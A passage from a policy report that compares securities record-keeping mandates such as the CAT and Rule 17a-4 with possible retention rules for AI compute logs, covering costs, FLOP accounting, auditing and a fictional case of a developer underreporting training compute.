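| 2025 budget, first version | $249 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in May | $228 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in November | $188 million |
| 2026 budget | $156 million |

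The first 2025 budget was about four and a half times the forecast. The 2026 budget, which the SEC cites in its April 2026 concept release, is still 2.8 times the forecast.

The November version of the 2025 budget included about $122 million for cloud services and $54 million for FINRA CAT, the company that runs the system. The remaining $12 million or so covered administration and other costs. If storage made up 40% of the cloud fees, as it did in the monthly bills, it cost roughly $49 million, or about a quarter of the budget. About a third of the cloud fees paid for something other than the live system, presumably mostly testing and development.

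Some of the savings came from doing less with the data. In December 2024 the SEC let the processor stop linking options market makers' quotes into order histories and move old working files to cheaper storage. The exchanges expected these changes to save $20 million in the first year and later raised the estimate to $30 million, according to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* of 27 March 2026. The exchanges estimated that the package in that order, as proposed, would save another $55 million to $73 million a year. The storage changes, including the cut in retention to three years, account for less than half of that.

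The cost of handling each event has fallen steadily. The figures below divide the CAT's cloud fees by the number of events it took in:

| Year | Cloud fees | Events | Cloud cost per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $136 million | 109 trillion | $1.25 |
| 2023 | $128 million | 116 trillion | $1.10 |
| 2024 | $135 million | 154 trillion | $0.88 |

The unit cost fell by 30% in two years, while growth in trading and quoting kept the total almost flat.

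The same calculation helps explain what went wrong in 2016. The planners expected 14.6 trillion records a year and total operating costs of $55.8 million, or $3.82 per million records. If the CAT keeps taking in 788 billion events per trading day, as it did in early 2026, it will receive about 199 trillion in the year, and a budget of $156 million would be about $0.79 per million events. The comparison is inexact because the planners may have counted records differently from how the exchanges count events. But the gap is so wide that it is fairly safe to conclude that the planners overestimated the cost of handling each record and underestimated the number of records by much more.

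### What brokers spend on reporting

The CAT's budget doesn't include what brokers spend on preparing and correcting their reports. Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, told the SEC in 2023 that brokers bore nearly all of the CAT's costs. It cited the SEC's 2016 estimate that brokers would bear 90% of the total even if they paid nothing towards building and running the central database.

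The remaining 10% had to cover both the database and the exchanges' own reporting. If the same split applied to yearly running costs, the $55.8 million forecast for the database was at most a tenth of the total, so the SEC expected brokers to spend at least $500 million a year. Citadel Securities argued that updated figures would be even higher, and blamed "a near-constant barrage" of changes to the technical specifications.

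CAT LLC, the exchanges' joint company, replied that Citadel Securities was confusing brokers' internal costs with the CAT's direct costs. That distinction matters for deciding how to share the CAT's bill, but both kinds of cost count in deciding whether the system is worth it.

Lowering one kind of cost can also raise the other. CAT LLC drew up a plan that would have saved $70 million to $90 million a year, but did not submit it because industry groups said that parts of it would raise brokers' compliance costs. It submitted a version that saved less. An AI regulator that collected compute logs centrally could likewise raise providers' costs if it simplified its own database in ways that forced every provider to rewrite its reporting software.

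### Who pays, and why they went to court

The exchanges and FINRA at first paid for the CAT themselves and planned to recover most of the money from brokers. They sought repayment of $518 million in costs incurred through the end of 2022. They agreed to bear themselves about $83 million in costs connected with Thesys Technologies, a contractor whose work on the system ended in 2019. Citadel Securities said that changing contractors wasted more than $100 million.

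In September 2023 the SEC approved a formula for sharing the cost. For each trade, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange where it took place each pay a third of the fee. FINRA pays the exchange's third for trades made off the exchanges. The fee depends on the number of shares traded, so a market maker that sends millions of quotes and rarely trades pays very little, even though quotes cause much of the expense.

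Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, the trade group that has attacked the CAT over privacy, challenged the formula. On 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the SEC's order. The court found that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their own third on to brokers through other fees, which could have left brokers paying everything. It also found that the SEC had relied on the 2016 cost forecast without accounting for how much the CAT's costs had risen since, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities Wins Case on SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025).

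The ruling was narrow. The court did not disturb the split into thirds, which the challengers had not disputed. It also declined to decide whether the CAT itself was lawful, because it could settle the case without doing so.

The exchanges stopped billing brokers in November 2025 and ran the CAT on reserve funds. CAT LLC warned that the exchanges might not lend it more money once the reserves ran out. *Citadel Securities Lobbies SEC For $119M CAT Fee Refund* (Corso, 2026) reports that Citadel Securities asked for the return of $119 million in fees that it said the exchanges had collected unlawfully.

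On 16 March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement in its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), a separate order from the one on cost savings, which has the same title. The replacement keeps the split into thirds but stops the exchanges from filing fees that directly pass their share on to brokers. Billing must end by 31 March 2028 unless the SEC acts again, because the agency did not want to set a permanent formula while it was reviewing the whole system. The SEC declined to address past fees, reasoning that the exchanges had charged them under rules in force at the time.

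The new fee applies to trades from May to December 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026). The rate is $0.000001 per share, according to an exchange's filing on Bureauify, a site that republishes official notices. Each broker would owe at most 0.03 cents on the 300-share trade in the earlier example.

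Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association went back to court within days of the new order. In July the Eleventh Circuit refused to suspend the order while it considered the case, finding in *American Securities Association v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) that the challengers had not made the required showing. The SEC's November 2026 proposal to run the CAT with money from Congress would end the dispute over how to divide the system's costs, but brokers would still pay for their own reporting.

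The 2016 forecast therefore misled the people who planned the CAT and later undermined the order meant to fund it. A regulator that charged compute providers for a central register would need to update its cost estimate before setting each new fee, even if the new figure was embarrassing.

### Pricing a compute log

Suppose a provider has 100,000 AI chips and records 100 performance counters on each chip every second, all year. This assumed rate is deliberately high, a hundred times the rate in the report's earlier examples. Each reading takes up eight bytes. The provider stores the time and the chip's identity once for each batch of readings, so they add very little data.

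bytes per second = 100,000 chips × 100 readings × 8 bytes = 80 million

That is about 6.9 terabytes a day, or 2.5 petabytes a year. After seven years the provider would hold 17.7 petabytes, and it could then delete a day's readings for each day it added.

Palikaras gives Amazon's April 2026 list prices as $0.023 per gigabyte per month for standard storage and $0.00099 for the cheapest archive tier. At those prices, keeping the full seven years of logs would cost about $210,000 a year in the archive tier or $4.9 million a year in standard storage. A large customer would probably negotiate a discount, but a second copy for safety would double the cost, and retrieving archived data usually costs extra.

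If the provider rented out all its chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, it would earn about $1.75 billion a year. The archive would cost roughly a hundredth of 1% of that revenue, and standard storage would cost less than a third of 1%. Two compliance clerks at the SEC's rate of $78 an hour would cost about $281,000 a year, which is more than the archive would cost.

The provider could also keep much less or much more than this. Developers regularly save a model's training state, which is the values the model has learned so far and the working figures needed to resume training after a crash. One copy takes up 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion learned values, assuming 14 bytes per value. The table's figures are for a provider that keeps each kind of record for seven years and already holds seven years' worth. The first row is based on an assumed 1,000 customers and 200 bytes per daily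 entry.

| What the provider keeps | New data per year | Yearly cost in archive | Yearly cost in standard storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily chip hours for each customer | 73 megabytes | Under 1 cent | 14 cents |
| One reading per chip per second | 25 terabytes | $2,100 | $49,000 |
| 100 readings per chip per second | 2.5 petabytes | $210,000 | $4.9 million |
| Monthly copies of one model's training state | 168 terabytes | $14,000 | $325,000 |
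| Hourly copies of one model's training state | 123 petabytes | $10.2 million | $237 million |

Seven years of hourly copies would fill about 860 petabytes, slightly more than the exchanges projected for the entire CAT in 2025. Demanding them would also be odd, because they would show how the model changed during training but not who used which chips, and they would contain the developer's most valuable secrets. If a regulator wanted some copies, for example to test an early version of a model that later caused harm, monthly ones would cost about 1/730 as much as hourly ones.

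The daily totals cost so little to store that a provider has no need to delete them to save on storage, even after seventy years. Storing second-by-second readings is a real but modest expense.

### Searching costs more than keeping

The storage prices cover only keeping the data. At 100 readings per chip per second, the provider would collect 864 billion readings a day, more than the CAT's average of 788 billion events per trading day in early 2026. If each reading cost as much to handle as a CAT event did in 2024, the cloud bill would be about $277 million a year, over 1,300 times the price of the archive.

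A provider would pay less than that, because a CAT event contains many more fields than a counter reading, and the processor has to check each event and link it to reports from other firms. Readings from one provider's own chips don't need that linking. But if a regulator wanted all providers' readings in one searchable database, checked for errors and matched by customer, the cost would rise some way from the lower figure towards the higher one. The regulator could avoid most of that extra cost by collecting only the daily totals centrally and leaving the readings with the providers until it needed them.

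The retention period affects the storage cost less than the number of counters or the type of storage does. Keeping the 100 readings per second for seven years instead of three multiplies the cost by 2.3, which adds about $120,000 a year in the archive. Recording 100 counters instead of one multiplies the cost by 100, and using standard storage instead of the archive multiplies it by 23.

A short phrase in a retention rule can determine which of these prices a firm pays, as Rule 17a-4 shows. If only its requirement of easy access for two years applied, the provider could keep two years of readings in standard storage and the other five in the archive, for about $1.5 million a year. But the rule also requires immediate access to electronic records. Applied to every chip reading, that requirement would rule out a slow archive and raise the bill to $4.9 million a year, enough to keep about 160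 years of readings in the archive.

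## Which parts of the three mandates would work for AI compute, and which would not?

Storing compute logs would be cheap, but the securities mandates also depend on institutions that Congress, the SEC and the industry have built since the 1930s. AI compute has a few of these institutions, and legislators could create some of the others fairly easily.

| Feature | What securities law relies on | Does AI compute have it? |
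|---|---|---|
| A registered firm to bind | Brokers, exchanges and auditors of public companies must register before doing business | No, but a statute could require it |
| A standard event to record | An order, a trade or the release of an audit report | Yes for chip hours, no for FLOP totals |
| A regulator that can demand and read the records | The SEC, FINRA and the PCAOB | Partly, in the EU |
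| A legal deadline that fixes the period | Limitation periods, though retention periods often differ from them | In the EU |
| An outside check on entries | The other firm in a trade, and the customer | For rented chips, but hardly for a company's own |
| Reach across borders | Foreign firms' wish to do business in US markets | Partly, for companies that sell models in the regulator's territory |

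### Firms to bind and regulators to read the records

A broker that loses its registration or its FINRA membership cannot operate, so it has a strong reason to obey. The EU's AI Act does not require compute providers to register, and the US government has revoked its order on reporting large clusters. A new law could define a provider by the capacity of its clusters. That order and California's vetoed bill both did this, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

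Companies that deliberately stay below the limit are a harder problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out one large training run together. At an H100's advertised speed, 5,000 chips have only a twentieth of the capacity at which either measure would have applied. Ansari points out that a model running on a customer's own machines is also not covered, because no cloud platform handles the work.

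Even with registered firms, a regulator needs legal power to demand the records and staff who understand them. The EU's AI Office can order some companies to retain documents, but the US has no close federal equivalent for compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that organizations specializing in safety evaluations of leading AI models employ only a few hundred people for this work. Checking chip logs takes different skills from testing models, so the estimate is only a rough guide to the shortage. The paper also notes that government agencies struggle to match private salaries, and recommends a nonprofit overseer, modelled on the PCAOB, that could pay more.

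### An order is an event, but a FLOP total is a calculation

When a customer orders 500 shares, the customer, the broker and the exchange all describe the order in much the same way. The nearest equivalent in AI is the chip hour, because a provider either assigned a chip to a customer for that hour or did not. A FLOP total is calculated from such records, and competent engineers can get very different totals for the same training run.

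The usual shortcut for a language model is:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the values that a model learns. For each token of training text, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (the forward pass) and about four to work out how to adjust its parameters (the backward pass). Many developers save memory by discarding the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass, which adds about two more operations per parameter. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, found that its runs used about 8.32 operations per parameter per token, mainly because of this recalculation.

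Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The shortcut of 6 operations per parameter per token gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 8.32 operations, the total is about 1.25 × 10^25, which is above it. The chips did the same work in both cases, and the developer could report the lower figure without believing it was false.

Monitoring software can also miss the repeated work. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run on 256 Nvidia GB200 chips. The training software reported 26% utilization, while counters on the chips showed 34%. The software's formula left out the repeated forward passes, and correcting it raised the figure to 33%.

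A poor guess about utilization can cause a larger error. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, calculates their compute for the EU's AI Act by multiplying chips, time, peak speed and utilization. For the larger model, it uses utilization rates measured at each stage of the smaller model's training. The result is about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would give. Both calculations use the same figure of about 88,000 chip hours.

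FLOP is also not a fully standard unit, because AI chips perform more operations per second on less precise numbers. On older Nvidia chips, switching from a 16-bit format to an 8-bit one roughly doubles the speed. On the newer Rubin chips it multiplies the speed by 4.4, according to Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A record of FLOP should therefore state the number format.

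Regulators would also have to decide which work to count toward a model. Developers train trial versions that they throw away, and they sometimes use one model to teach another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving out discarded versions and repeated operations. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this would let developers hide much of their work. They want developers to count everything they spend on a project. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that helped teach it.

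Casper and colleagues allow some exceptions of their own. A developer could leave out the compute behind models and data that others give away, but it could exploit this by releasing a half-trained model for free and then continuing to train it. They suggest closing this loophole by counting anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. A developer could also leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society. This exception will cause arguments, since training a model to refuse criminal requests may also make it easier to sell. Casper and colleagues also want developers to file itemized reports that justify each estimate and exclusion, much as companies send financial reports to the SEC.

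Chips might one day attribute work to models automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a secure processor attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. An inspector could then trace the receipts from the finished model back to the start of training. The system would need to avoid counting the same work twice when two results build on the same earlier result, and legislators would still have to decide whether to count the work spent on discarded versions.

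A retention rule should cover the inputs used to calculate total compute as well as the total itself. If a provider keeps records of chip hours, chip types, number formats and counter readings, a regulator can recalculate the FLOP years later under whatever definition the law uses. The record should also include the developer's own figure and method, because a court may have to decide whether a low figure was a lie or the result of a defensible formula.

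### What an old total is worth

Even an accurate compute total is a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it used to be. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a 4 December post by Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so they would have fallen below the reporting level in the revoked US order.

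A regulator therefore cannot judge an old compute total without knowing what methods the developer had at the time. Nesov gives a hypothetical example in which a model once needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods make training three times as efficient. A developer could then build an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP, so the records for the two models would differ by a factor of three.

A log would also be misleading if it covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. They were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the improvement came from later training, which a log of all chip hours would include.

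The forum user backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build dangerous models. This is a serious objection to a register that covers only the largest clusters. It does much less to weaken the case for keeping records as evidence, because a developer that reports half the compute it used has filed a false report, however capable its model is.

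The disclosure also gives a reason to keep records. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute Claude models needed had typically been too high. If well-informed outsiders cannot accurately estimate the figure for a current model, an investigator is unlikely to reconstruct it from public information five years later.

Records of how a company divides its compute may stay useful longer than totals for individual models, since Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how leading companies allocate their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database in which each company logs all its work in chip hours, with details such as the user, chip type, model and type of work.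 The type of work would again be the easiest entry to dispute.

### Deadlines, outside checks and borders

The EU could base the retention period for compute records on its existing limitation period, which gives the AI Office five years to penalize an infringement. The US currently has no general federal duty to report training compute, so it has no specific offence whose limitation period could serve the same purpose. If legislators wrote the reporting duty, limitation period and retention period together, they could avoid a mismatch like the CAT's.

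Outside checks are harder to create by statute. Every trade has two sides, and the customer receives a confirmation, so a broker who invents a trade has to explain why nobody else has a record of it. The customer's bill provides a similar but weaker check on rented chips, but there is no such check when a company uses its own.

Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting" as a substitute. A data center registers what its chips did, outsiders verify the entries, and the data center shows that too few unexplained chip hours remain for a forbidden training run. To verify an entry, inspectors could rerun part of a job in another data center, but everyone would have to trust that data center with the developer's secrets. Staff interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology, but they depend on someone being willing to talk.

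Dean and Larsen concede that their basic logging system would not stop a determined cheat, but argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. A company that misreported 6% of the chip hours of 100,000 H100s, running all year at 40% utilization, could still hide about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than seven times the EU's threshold.

Securities regulators can enforce their rules on foreign firms by controlling access to a market those firms want to enter. The PCAOB could fine Deloitte's Brazilian firm because the firm had chosen to audit a company under US rules. The EU uses the same approach for AI when it requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative who keeps their documentation. But a foreign compute provider that sells nothing in the EU has little reason to obey a European record-keeping rule, and its own country's law may forbid it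 to hand over data.

The problem is worse for inference, when a model is in use, than for training. A user in one country may send a question to a company based in a second, which answers it on chips designed in a third and housed in a fourth. Ansari notes that for a training run, the provider and the chip vendor mostly come from the country where the data center is located. A regulator would therefore have a better chance of getting complete records of training than of inference.

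### What AI researchers have taken from finance

Brundage and colleagues want independent experts with access to confidential records to audit leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. Compute logs would be part of the evidence, and an auditor could compare the compute a company declared with what it logged. Brundage and colleagues liken the safety reports that companies publish with new models to financial statements, and the measures that track compute to the internal controls that a financial auditor tests.

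Brundage and colleagues also warn against copying the weaknesses of financial auditing. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about auditors who follow a checklist and risk missing a deeper problem. A compute auditor could easily do the same by confirming that the log has an entry for every chip on the provider's list without checking whether the list omits a new building. They would fix the goals of an audit but let the methods change, because standards can take years to update while AI changes within months. They acknowledge that loose standards may lead companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

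Another weakness is that clients pay their auditors. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing both if it was too strict. Insurers, an industry-wide levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay AI auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues recommend studying these options before choosing one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They also conclude that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, so a regulator should not rely on them alone to find hidden training runs.

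Ansari compares monitoring AI models in use with the rules against money laundering, which require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Governments have developed those rules over thirty years, across more than 200 jurisdictions. Ansari concludes that cloud companies could identify customers on a similar scale. Regulators should adjust the reporting thresholds over time instead of fixing them in legislation, and would need international bodies to stop customers from moving elsewhere.

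The comparison between banks and compute providers is strongest for customer identity. It is weaker for amounts, because a bank knows exactly how many dollars a customer moved, while a compute provider may not know how many FLOP a customer's job used. Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the advice on thresholds, since a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would already be out of date.

Ansari also draws on aviation, which keeps incident reports separate from liability and investigators separate from regulators. Under similar rules, a provider might admit that it had failed to log a cluster for a month. But a compute log would also have to serve as evidence in prosecutions, so the rules should protect only honest mistakes.

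### Three possible designs

A law on compute records could follow any of the three mandates. A version of Rule 17a-4 would require providers to keep their own logs and hand them over on request. A version of the workpaper rules would require each developer to assemble a file on every large training run and seal it soon after the run ended. A version of the CAT would require providers to send daily chip hours to a central database, using one code for each customer.

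| | Provider's logs | Sealed file per run | Central database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evidence of | Which chips a customer used, and when | How the developer calculated its total, and who objected | One customer's use of several providers |
| Confidentiality | Regulator sees data only on request | Very sensitive, but outsiders rarely open it | Regulator can always see every customer's usage |
| Main cost | Compliance staff | Skilled staff and outside auditors | Software, error correction and staff |
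| What a thief could learn | One provider's customers and their usage | The methods behind one model | How much compute each developer uses |

Confidentiality is an obstacle to all three mandates. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. A compute regulator would need a legal right to use such evidence in court and strict rules about who else could see it.

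Provider-held logs reveal the least in normal times. A thief would have to break into several companies to get a complete record, though a provider's defences may be no better than the regulator's. Storage would be a minor expense, but the regulator has to know which provider to ask.

A sealed file needs little storage but a lot of skilled people's time. It would do the most damage of the three if it leaked, because it explains how the developer trained the model. The law could reduce that damage by keeping copies of the model out of the file. The developer could also keep the file and send the regulator only its hash. An outsider would still have to check the file before it is sealed, because a dishonest developer could otherwise seal a false account.

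A central database of daily totals would be tiny compared with the CAT. The records of 50 providers with 1,000 customers each would take up less than 4 gigabytes a year, so most of the cost would come from matching customers and correcting errors.

But it would be the most attractive target for thieves and spies, since a sudden jump in one developer's chip hours could reveal that a new model was on the way. Because such information loses value with age, providers could report each quarter's totals three months late. This would make a theft less harmful but would also delay the discovery of any violation.

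### An illustrative case

In this fictional case, a law requires developers to report the compute used for every large model and imposes extra duties above 10^25 FLOP. Prosecutors have five years from a false report to bring charges.

A developer trains a model for 90 days, from 1 January to 31 March 2027, on 3,000 H100s at Provider A and another 3,000 at Provider B. At 40% utilization, each group of chips performs about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of about 1.9 × 10^25. On 10 March an engineer emails a manager insisting that the company report both groups. On 14 April the developer reports only Provider A's chips, which keeps the declared total below the threshold.

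On 30 September 2029, 30 months after the run ended, the engineer tells the regulator. Prosecutors bring charges on 31 March 2032, at 60 months, with two weeks to spare. At 30 months, all the records still exist under any of the three retention periods. By 60 months, the position is different:

| Record | Retention period starts | Under three years | Under six years | Under seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
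| Providers' daily logs | On the day of each entry | Deletable since January to March 2030 | Kept until January to March 2033 | Kept until January to March 2034 |
| Developer's sealed file | When it closes, on 14 April 2027 | Deletable since 14 April 2030 | Kept until 14 April 2033 | Kept until 14 April 2034 |
| Central database | On the day of each entry | Deletable since January to March 2030 | Kept until January to March 2033 | Kept until January to March 2034 |

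If providers alone keep records, the regulator has no reason to contact Provider B until the engineer comes forward. Provider B's log then shows 6.48 million chip hours that the developer never declared. Under a three-year period, Provider B could start deleting those entries on 1 January 2030, three months after the engineer spoke. The regulator could preserve them by demanding copies before then. If the engineer had waited another ten months, until the end of July 2030, Provider B could already have deleted the whole log.

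If the law copied Rule 17a-4's mix of retention periods, Provider B would have to keep its daily totals for six years, but the developer could delete the engineer's email after three, in March 2030. Without a copy of the email, prosecutors in 2032 could prove how many chips the developer had used but would struggle to prove that its managers knew the report was false.

The sealed file would help most with that question. The developer would probably have left Provider B out of it, so reading it in 2027 might not have exposed the lie. But the rules would have required the file to include the engineer's objection. If the objection is there, it shows that managers were warned. If it is missing, the engineer's own copy of the email shows that the file was incomplete when the developer sealed it. The hash would also stop the developer from adding an innocent explanation after the investigation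 began.

Only the central database could have exposed the false report in April 2027, without a whistleblower. It would have shown 12.96 million chip hours under the developer's code, twice as many as the report accounted for. Somebody would have had to compare the two figures, and the developer could have replied that Provider B's chips were doing unrelated work. If the developer had rented those chips through a subsidiary with a different code, the database might have shown nothing unusual.

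A six-year rule and a seven-year rule give the same result here, because both outlast the deadline for charges. The extra year would matter if the developer waited to file the false report until it released the model on 1 February 2028. Prosecutors would then have until 1 February 2033 to bring charges, but a six-year rule would let Provider B start deleting its logs a month before that.

For the developer's own file, the law could solve this by starting the retention period on the date of the report. That would not work for Provider B, which cannot know when its customer files a report or that the report omits it. Its logs would need a fixed retention period long enough to cover the limitation period plus the longest likely delay between training a model and reporting it.
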